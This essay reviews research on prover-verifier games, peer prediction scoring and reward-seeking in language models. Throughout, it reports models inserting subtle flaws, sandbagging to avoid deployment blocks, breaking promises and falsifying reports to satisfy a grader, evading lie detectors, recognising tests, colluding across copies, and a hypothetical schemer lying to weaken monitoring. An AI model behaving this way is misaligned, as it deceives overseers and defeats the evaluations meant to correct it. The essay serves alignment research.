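The sneaky solutions became subtler. An early one answered a question about selling lemonade by discussing the meaning of the word "lemonade". A later one, calculating how much paint three rooms need, gave 1,150 square feet divided by 400 square feet per gallon as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so its answer was four gallons instead of three. The prompt for sneaky solutions included a request for a subtle flaw and a warning of "negative feedback if the flaw is too obvious". This prompt stayed the same throughout, so the change between rounds must have come from training.

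To test how legible the solutions were to people, Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each one and collected about 16,000 judgements. For comparison, they also trained a prover only to get the right answer. According to OpenAI's summary of the research, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors on that prover's solutions as on less optimised ones. Its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible.

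People judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and faster as the rounds went on. By the end, accuracy had risen, and the solutions were as legible as the original model's, but not more so.

The evidence that people found later sneaky solutions harder to judge is weaker. It comes from a pilot in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, so tiredness could explain the added difficulty.

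OpenAI reported that the game raised accuracy about half as much as training for correctness alone, a shortfall researchers call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the final accuracies at about 60% for the game and 80% for correctness alone.

### What the known answers explain

This training needs the correct answer to every problem. The program uses these answers to teach the verifier which solutions are correct, to balance the verifier's examples and to decide whether the prover gains or loses reward. The other prover, trained with the same answers but without a game, learned more mathematics, so the game doesn't explain the gain in accuracy.

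The game might explain the legibility, because the known answers don't show whether a solution is clear. The verifier's score rewards solutions that a weak model can follow, and this seems to help people too. But part of the difference may come from how hard training pushed for correctness. People found the other prover's solutions harder to judge the longer it trained, and Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that they could have stopped its training earlier, when it was less accurate but more legible. Comparing the two methods at equal accuracy would show how much legibility the game adds.

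It is also unclear how much the sneaky role contributes. In another experiment, a single prover without a role was rewarded with the verifier's score, and the verifier learned from the prover's correct and incorrect solutions between rounds. The verifier still became harder to exploit, but people didn't become significantly better at judging the solutions. This is some evidence that the sneaky role helps people judge solutions, but the human data come from the same flawed pilot.

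### A translator for a fixed solver

Kirchner and colleagues suggested having one model find the answer and another explain it, which might avoid the legibility tax. Kim and Lee turned this idea into a game in February 2026. They train a solver for correctness alone, then freeze it. A faithful translator rewrites the solver's solution so that a verifier can check it, and must keep the solver's answer whether it is right or wrong. A sneaky translator also sees the true answer and argues for a different one.

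In equilibrium, three conditions hold:

- The faithful translator always keeps the solver's answer.
- The verifier accepts the faithful translation whenever that answer is correct.
- The verifier rejects every solution with a wrong answer.

The solver doesn't have to be correct. If it is wrong, the faithful translator presents the wrong answer and the verifier rejects it.

Kim and Lee used two small models, Llama 2 7B (2023) for the solver and the translators, and Qwen2 1.5B (2024) for the verifier. The table shows their accuracy on 1,024 school mathematics problems after two rounds.

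| System | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 9.6 |
| Solver alone | 57.0 |
| Solver and faithful translator | 56.9 |
| Prover from an ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3 |

The faithful translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so accuracy could hardly have fallen. A translator that wrote a page of nonsense and then copied the answer would have done equally well, so the table shows that the translator is faithful but not that its solutions are legible.

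There is less evidence about legibility. The sneaky translator needed more training to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, and the faithful translations became shorter and more structured. Kim and Lee didn't test them on people.

The comparison with the ordinary game is also uneven, because the prover in that game had to write a checkable solution without first reasoning about the problem, while the translator started from a finished solution. Kim and Lee name this difference as another possible main cause of the gap.

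Only the translators and the verifier face the game's payoff, so the solver's honesty depends entirely on its earlier training. This matters less if the verifier rejects every wrong answer, whether the solver lied or made a mistake. But the translator has to be faithful only to the solver's final answer and may write a new argument for it, so a reader can learn whether the answer is correct without learning how the solver reached it.

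The training reward again departs from the theorem, in which the faithful translator gains from being convincing even when the solver is wrong. In training, an above-average translation of a wrong answer loses more reward the higher the verifier scores it, but a below-average one earns −2. For example, four translations of a wrong answer with normalised scores of 1.5, 0.3, −0.8 and −1.0 earn −1.5, −0.3, −2 and −2. Training therefore favours a mildly convincing case for the wrong answer over an unconvincing one, which would be easier to reject.

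### Preference training on peer prediction scores

Both of these games need known answers. Peer prediction is meant to work without them, and Qiu and colleagues tested it as a training signal. They first made Llama 3.1 8B less truthful by fine-tuning it on 50,000 deceptive answers. Its accuracy fell from 50.8% to 43.1% after 2,000 steps, 37.5% after 5,000 and 34.2% after 7,000. They then tried to repair each of these three models:

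1. Four copies of Llama 3.1 8B answered each question, one of them with instructions to deceive.
2. An expert with only 135 million parameters supplied the probabilities for the log-probability score, which ranked the four answers.
3. A program paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one.
4. The deceptive model trained on 120,000 such pairs.

Accuracy then rose to at least 47.9%, 44.1% and 43.2%, so each model regained about half or more of what it had lost. This training did not use the true answers, which served only to measure the result.

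The training method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes a fixed list of answer pairs and adjusts the model's weights to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. The model never submits its own answer for scoring, so it can't try a vaguer answer or a different lie and find out what payoff it would get. The payoff was used only before training, to determine which answer in each pair was preferred.

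The ranking doesn't have to be very accurate. Suppose the deceptive answer comes last on 40% of questions and first on 15%. Then 48,000 pairs favour an honest answer over a deceptive one, 18,000 do the reverse, and the rest compare two honest answers. DPO has a setting β that controls how far the model may move from its starting point. If all these pairs are alike, the training loss is lowest when

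β × (change in log odds of honest over deceptive) = ln(48/18) = 0.98.

With β at 0.1, a common value, the log odds rise by 9.8, which multiplies the odds by about 18,000. Real training stops well short of this, but a score that is right more often than wrong can still greatly change a model's behaviour.

### Ranking by a score instead of paying it

Honesty has the highest expected score under the peer prediction theorem. The training pairs keep only the order of the scores, and an answer with a lower expected score can still win most comparisons.

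In the earlier example of two judges who agree 80% of the time, an honest verdict raises the expert's probability for a matching one from 0.5 to 0.8. Suppose the first judge could add an overconfident argument that raised it to 0.95. The scores would be:

| Report | Score when the judges agree | Score when they disagree | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.47 | −0.92 | 0.19 |
| Overconfident | 0.64 | −2.30 | 0.05 |

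A judge who received the score as a payoff would do better on average by being honest. But the overconfident report ranks higher on 80% of questions, so training on pairs of these reports would teach a model to exaggerate. Forecasting competitions, which also reward rank, have the same problem. Measuring accuracy wouldn't reveal the exaggeration, since both reports give the same verdict.

### The theorem or better data

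Qiu and colleagues interpret the recovery as a sign that peer prediction is robust against optimisation pressure, consistent with their theorem for large pools. A simpler explanation, which involves no game, is that the preferred answers were better. Three of the four copies had no instructions to deceive, so the damaged model could have recovered by learning to answer like an ordinary Llama. Geng, Ivison and colleagues argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a difference in quality within each pair is enough for a model to learn. They show that training on pairs of weak answers can improve a model beyond the quality of either answer.

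The comparison with ordinary judges fits this simpler account. Qiu and colleagues repeated the training with pairs ranked by a judge's grades. Peer prediction with the 135-million-parameter expert restored more accuracy than either a judge of the same size or one with 7 billion parameters. The training method stayed the same, so the difference must come from how well peer prediction and the judges ranked the answers. This is good evidence that the score helps select data, but it doesn't show that any model responded to an incentive.

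The result is somewhat surprising, because in the earlier test across many questions, a 7-billion-parameter judge's grades tracked correctness better than a 135-million-parameter expert's scores. But training pairs compare answers to the same question, so a score that is much higher for some questions than for others can correlate poorly with correctness overall and still rank the four answers to each question well. Whole-number grades may also tie often, leaving the choice of pair to chance. The earlier test also used different participants.

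Qiu and colleagues also found that training on the pairs raised the model's peer prediction score, even with a different expert from the one that had ranked them. This makes it less likely that the model merely learned one expert's quirks. But an ordinary improvement in its answers would raise the score too.

Several experiments could separate the two explanations:

- Ignore the score and pair honest answers with deceptive ones according to the prompts that produced them. If accuracy recovers just as well, the score contributed only a way to sort the answers.
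- Rank answers from a pool where most participants are deceptive. With a larger expert, such participants scored higher than honest ones, so training on those rankings should make an honest model deceptive. The theorem wouldn't prevent this, because it assumes that the others are honest.
- Let the model write new answers, score them and train on the results, over and over. If honesty really earns the most, accuracy should keep rising with the score, or at least not fall.

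The last experiment comes closest to testing the theorem, because the model would be searching for a best response. The participants and the expert would also have to learn, because the theorem describes an equilibrium among all of them. In their experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained one model and kept all the others fixed. Their slides for a talk on the work list resistance to collusion and training all three roles together as future directions.

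### Whether training reaches the end point

In all these designs, the payoff affects a model only by determining what training reinforces. The prover and the translators learn from rewards for their own attempts, while the model trained on peer prediction learns from answers that a program has already sorted. The theorems describe a possible endpoint of this training, so they apply to a trained model only if training reaches it.

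Kirchner and colleagues say they have no formal guarantee of finding an equilibrium efficiently with neural networks, so they aim for an approximate local equilibrium. Their attacks on the verifier directly test whether training reached equilibrium, because no sneaky prover could fool the verifier there. But if an attack fails after 8,000 steps, a longer one might still succeed.

The peer prediction experiment is further from its end point. Feng and colleagues' convergence theorem covers agents that keep adjusting to each other and know what each of their options would have earned. A model trained once on a fixed list of pairs meets neither condition, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

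More searching during training would bring it closer to what the theorems assume, but would also expose any weakness in the payoff. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion* compares DPO with a reinforcement learning method that lets models explore, using an imperfect lie detector as part of the training signal. The DPO-trained models deceived less than 25% of the time at realistic detector accuracies. Some of the models that explored learned to evade the detector and deceived more than 85% of the time. Exploration led to honest models when the detector caught enough lies, or when training kept the model close enough to its starting point.

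DPO can therefore give good results with a signal that a model could learn to exploit, so the recovery that Qiu and colleagues found is only weak evidence that honesty earns the highest peer prediction score. A lie detector rewards any lie it misses, whereas peer prediction is supposed to make honesty the best strategy even for a model that searches hard for alternatives. Researchers could test this only by letting a model search for those alternatives.

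## Whether models trained on other rewards pursue scores anyway

Most of the models in these games were not trained on the game's payoff, but developers have trained nearly all recent models by reinforcement learning on other tasks. That training may have made some of them reward-seeking, meaning that they choose whatever they expect to score well. Such a model might pursue a peer prediction score the first time it encountered one. The theorem could then apply to it without any training on that score.

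### Reward as reinforcement

Alex Turner argued in 2022 that reward is not, in general, what a trained agent optimises. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever computations in the network led to a rewarded action. If a robot is rewarded for putting rubbish away, training strengthens the computations that recognise rubbish, approach it and pick it up. The reward is a number in the training program, and the robot may never observe or represent it. Training can therefore produce a robot that collects rubbish well without pursuing reward.

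*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) mentions a well-known example of a program learning a habit instead of the intended goal. The program was rewarded for collecting a coin in a game, but it learned to run to the right through the level, which had earned just as much reward in training. A language model's honesty or flattery may be a similar habit, in which case a new scoring rule would not change it.

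Training can strengthen only what a model already does at least occasionally. A simple robot has no thoughts about reward, so training cannot strengthen them. Language models, however, are trained on text about reinforcement learning and test suites, and they sometimes reason about how someone will mark their work. If this reasoning leads to higher scores, the mechanism that Turner describes would strengthen it too, and pursuing reward could itself become a habit.

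### Motives that score equally well

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) starts from the same mechanism. It uses the term "cognitive pattern" for any computation that influences a model's actions. A pattern gains influence when the actions it produces cause training to strengthen it. To predict which patterns training will strengthen, the paper uses a causal graph that runs from actions, through test results and reward, to influence over the deployed model.

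In the simplest version of the graph, three kinds of motive do as well as possible:

- A fitness-seeker wants influence over the deployed model for its own sake, or something that closely causes it, such as reward. Reward-seekers belong here.
- A schemer wants something that deployment would help it get, such as long-term power, and earns reward in order to be deployed.
- A kludge is a mixture of narrower drives, such as passing tests and pleasing one particular reward model, that together produce the highest-scoring behaviour.

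All three behave identically in training, so you can't tell from the training record which one a model has. Mallen later clarified that the difference matters because models that behave the same in training can behave very differently in deployment.

Reward-seeking has an advantage over a kludge of narrower drives because it is general. Whenever a model has no habit suited to a task but can tell what would score well, training strengthens the general motive. On the other hand, developers may use only a few kinds of reward, in which case one drive for each would be enough. Training also stops well short of the optimum. Mallen and Shlegeris think many current models finish training without ever having tried some of the cheats that would have been rewarded, and so keep more of the habits they acquired in pretraining. An honest habit could survive in the same way, even if graders sometimes reward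 dishonesty.

One commenter objected that the model leaves out reflection, in which an AI examines and revises its own aims. Mallen accepted this in a clarification and added that reflection might be the main source of AI motives. Another commenter disputed the argument that schemers are likely because so many different long-term goals lead to scheming, writing that counting goals is no guide to probability without some account of which goals neural networks tend to learn. A third pointed out that developers also shape motives with written descriptions of the character they want, which fits poorly into a theory built around reward. Mallen replied that the causal graph can include such training, though the selection mechanism might be complicated.

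Mallen and Shlegeris concede that the order of events could matter. If training punishes a crude cheat early on, the model may never try a subtler version that would have been rewarded. These objections make it harder to predict which motive a model will end up with, but they don't make high scores better evidence of that motive.

### A toy model of reward-seeking

In *Physics of RL* (Meinke, 2026), a mathematical model addresses the question of when reward-seeking should win. It sorts a language model's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't. If a share *p* of attempts are reward-seeking and earn *a* on average, while the others earn *b*, the average reward is

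*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*.

Training can change all three numbers. It raises *p* when *a* is greater than *b*, and the more often the model uses a skill, the faster training improves that skill.

Suppose a model reasons about the grader in one attempt in a thousand, and earns a reward of 0.6 when it does and 0.3 when it doesn't. Training favours these reward-seeking attempts because they earn twice as much. But the model gets 999 times as much practice at ordinary attempts. If those come to earn 0.6 while reward-seeking is still rare, the advantage disappears and *p*, the share of attempts that are reward-seeking, may stay low. Reward-seeking can also become common without an initial advantage, if the model gets better at it fast enough.

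Training on more kinds of task can favour reward-seeking over ordinary skills. A habit of working out what the grader rewards may carry over between tasks more readily than a specific skill such as sorting lists. Each additional task then strengthens reward-seeking in all the others but does little for the ordinary skills. In Meinke's simulations, the rarer reward-seeking was at the start, the more varied the training had to be before it became dominant. The relation was roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in the starting frequency multiplied the required number of tasks by about the same factor.

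This shows that reward-seeking could spread from a rare beginning without anyone intending it. Whether it does depends on how well each skill transfers, which nobody has measured for the training of a leading model. Meinke assumes that getting better at the ordinary skill doesn't help reward-seeking attempts at all, and calls this "probably pretty unrealistic". Dropping the assumption would make reward-seeking more likely to spread.

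One commenter objected that the model leaves out the effort of learning a skill. If seeking reward still requires the ordinary skill for each task, also learning to reason about graders may not be worthwhile. Another argued that the model conflates two questions: whether an AI plans ahead, and whether it treats the grading process as something it can influence. An AI could plan carefully to satisfy a flawed scoring rule without ever thinking of changing the rule.

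*Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* uses a second toy model to emphasise that the result can depend on which strategies a model happens to explore first. Meinke proposes to test such claims by giving small language models a known advantage from reward-seeking and then training them on different numbers of tasks.

### Models that reason about graders

Developers have already seen models reason about grading without being prompted to. In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied versions of o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025, during reinforcement learning that aimed only to make the model more capable, before any safety training. During this training, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Broader reasoning about feedback and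 oversight, which they call metagaming, increased in both alignment tests and difficult engineering tasks. In at least one test, it increased even though total reasoning stayed about the same.

It was much rarer in ordinary use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled conversations with OpenAI's coding agent and 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. These figures cover only what the models wrote down.

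Anthropic also examined its models' internal activations for awareness of grading. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 leaps forward*, Claude Opus 4.8's activations indicated such awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the response mentioned grading. The article also reports that in a UK AI Security Institute test, the model told real deployment data from synthetic copies 79% of the time, compared with 68% for its predecessor. For the later Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Digital Applied (2026) reports that in coding tasks where cheating the grader was a serious risk, about 24% of training episodes showed hidden awareness of grading, and 6% showed the model exploiting it.

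### Awareness and action

A model can reason about being evaluated without pursuing a high score. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found reasoning about oversight alongside both good and bad behaviour. In one test, a survey about how much power the model preferred to have, this reasoning increased during training, while the rate of misbehaviour ended close to where it started.

In another test, the released version of o3 learned that a high score would block its deployment. It deliberately underperformed in 10.8% of attempts, apparently in part because of that consequence. A model can therefore use its awareness of a grader to pursue an aim that conflicts with scoring well.

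Other evidence does connect awareness to pursuit of the score. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes tests in which a late training version of o3 acted on a hint when the field containing it was named "reward", "score" or "grade", but not when the name suggested something to avoid, such as "cost" or "loss". An earlier version and the released model acted on the hint less often. A model that followed any conspicuous hint would have acted on it whatever the field was called.

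Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about their graders by training two copies of each model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. They used training because a model may recognise that it is being tested if the prompt states what the grader rewards. One copy learned that OpenAI's grader rewards finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. The first copy would be more honest if the model follows its developers' wishes, and the second would be more honest if it seeks reward.

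Setting the two authorities against each other solved a problem with earlier trials. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership had learned from documents that EU law favoured a certain coding style. It adopted the style because it reasoned that the leadership must endorse EU law. Similarly, a model that wanted to please users could follow the grader's taste because it assumed that users had the same taste.

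In the main honesty test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could complete its coding task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards completion | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewarded completion roughly doubled the early version's odds of breaking a promise and multiplied the late version's odds by 68. The pattern was similar in a second test, where the model had to decide whether to falsify a report, and in questions of coding style, such as the choice between single and double quotation marks. Over four stages of training, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, leadership and EU law, while its choices among those three changed comparatively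 little.

This is the test of a changed payoff, done by changing what the model believes the payoff to be. It is the best evidence so far that training on other rewards can produce a model that acts for a score. However, it comes from one training run of an older model, and from versions without safety training. Teaching a model new beliefs also changes its weights, which may affect more than those beliefs. Some models may have favoured the grader because the documents about it were more convincing, although that wouldn't explain why the effect grew during training.

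Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on three models they had trained to please a known authority. It correctly identified the models trained to please the grader and the leadership, but in three of four tests the one trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. They attribute this to weak training of that model, not to the method.

Safety training doesn't necessarily remove the tendency. The released version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shifted its coding style by an average of 33 percentage points towards what the grader favoured. A version that had learned to cheat on coding tests during reinforcement learning by Redwood Research shifted by 86 points. The same comparison for Kimi K2.5, another released model, gave shifts of 2 and 15 points, so the effect varies greatly between models.

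### Graded and ungraded settings

A model may also seek reward in some settings and not in others. The blogger nostalgebraist argues this in *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* (2026), which distinguishes reflexes instilled by reward from flexible pursuit of reward. A reflex stays the same whatever the model learns in the conversation, while a model that pursues reward changes its methods when the evidence changes. Fable 5, for example, can explain accurately why certain mannerisms don't work on a user who has objected to them, but it keeps using them, which it would not do if it were trying to please that user.

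In nostalgebraist's experience, models' faults in everyday work are reflexes like this one, and models pursue reward flexibly in tasks that look like graded exercises. Schoen replied that models regularly cheat in ordinary coding work too, but thought it reasonable to say that how much they cheat depends on context. They disagree partly about how much weight to give one person's experience.

If context matters, a prompt that explains a peer prediction score could bring out reward-seeking that an ordinary question would not, because the prompt looks like a graded exercise. In the experiments that offered models money or a preferred outcome, the reward usually had little effect on the quality of their work. But a model that tries to score well with its grader may still ignore a fictional payment, and it may not treat a peer prediction score as its grade either.

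### One question put to three models

Suppose a developer asks a model whether some code is correct and tells it that its verdict will earn the log-probability score. Internally, the model classifies the code as incorrect. As in the earlier example, two honest judges agree 80% of the time, so an honest verdict earns 0.19 on average.

A habitually honest model answers "incorrect". It would give the same answer for a flat fee, or for nothing, so its honesty doesn't depend on the guarantee. The developer is relying on the model's habit, and needs evidence that the habit extends to this kind of question.

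A reward-seeker also answers "incorrect" if it expects the other judge to be honest and the expert to be accurate, so the guarantee covers it. But if the other judge approves exactly the longer half of the programs, and the expert has learned this, the reward-seeker can earn ln(1/0.5), or 0.69, on every question by approving the same programs. It will also abandon the peer prediction score if it suspects that some other grade matters more.

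How far ahead a reward-seeker looks also matters. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward* suggests that models seeking reward beyond the current episode would probably cooperate with other copies of themselves. Copies acting as judges could give up points now to establish a shared code that earns them more later, and the theorems don't cover such collusion.

A third model has another aim, perhaps to get this faulty code into use because the fault would weaken the company's monitoring. It answers "correct". If the expert assumes the model is honest, the lie lowers its score by 0.83 points on average, but the model may not be pursuing points at all. Even if the developer keeps only high-scoring judges and the model aims to be kept, one lie in a hundred verdicts would barely affect its chances. An honest judge's total over a hundred questions averages 19, with a standard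 deviation of about 5.5, so a loss of 0.83 is small compared with the normal variation.

This third model satisfies neither condition for an honest answer: it has no firm habit of honesty and no overriding interest in the score.

### Telling them apart

All three models could answer ordinary questions honestly and earn similar scores, so the experiment has to change which answer scores best. Researchers could start with code that a model judges reliably when nobody mentions a score, which gives them an estimate of its private verdict. They could then compare three conditions, and the table shows what each model should do if it doesn't suspect a test.

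| What scores best | Habitually honest model | Reward-seeker | Model that wants certain faulty code used |
|---|---|---|---|
| An honest verdict | Honest | Honest | Lies about that code |
| Approving long programs | Honest | Approves long programs | Lies about that code |
| Nothing, as there is no score | Honest | No clear prediction | Lies about that code |

The second condition separates the reward-seeker from the habitually honest model. Researchers would also have to ask each model which answer scores best, since a reward-seeker that had misunderstood the rule might look honest. To make the experiment look less like a test, they could teach the rules through documents, as Højmark and colleagues did. The documents should add that the developers want honest verdicts whatever scores best, so that a model couldn't approve long programs out of loyalty to its developers.

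A model with another aim is harder to find, because researchers don't know which code it cares about, and it may behave well whenever it suspects a test. Mallen and Shlegeris discuss "honest tests", in which developers credibly offer a high reward for harmful behaviour. A reward-seeker accepts, even if it knows the developers will then try to remove the tendency. An honest model refuses, but a schemer that wants to be deployed does too, so the test can't distinguish between them.

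*11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* describes two ways to look for a hidden condition on good behaviour. Researchers can search for it in the network's internal computations, or make the model believe that the condition no longer holds. For the second method, they could teach one copy of the model that people check every verdict and another that nobody does. A habitually honest model would give the same verdicts in both cases, while a model with a hidden aim might lie only when it thought nobody was checking.

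The method works only if the model believes the documents. In the online discussion of *Measuring reward-seeking via contrastive belief updates*, a commenter asked whether the method works partly because developers don't yet use such measurements in training. If they did, training could favour models that recognise planted beliefs and behave well anyway.
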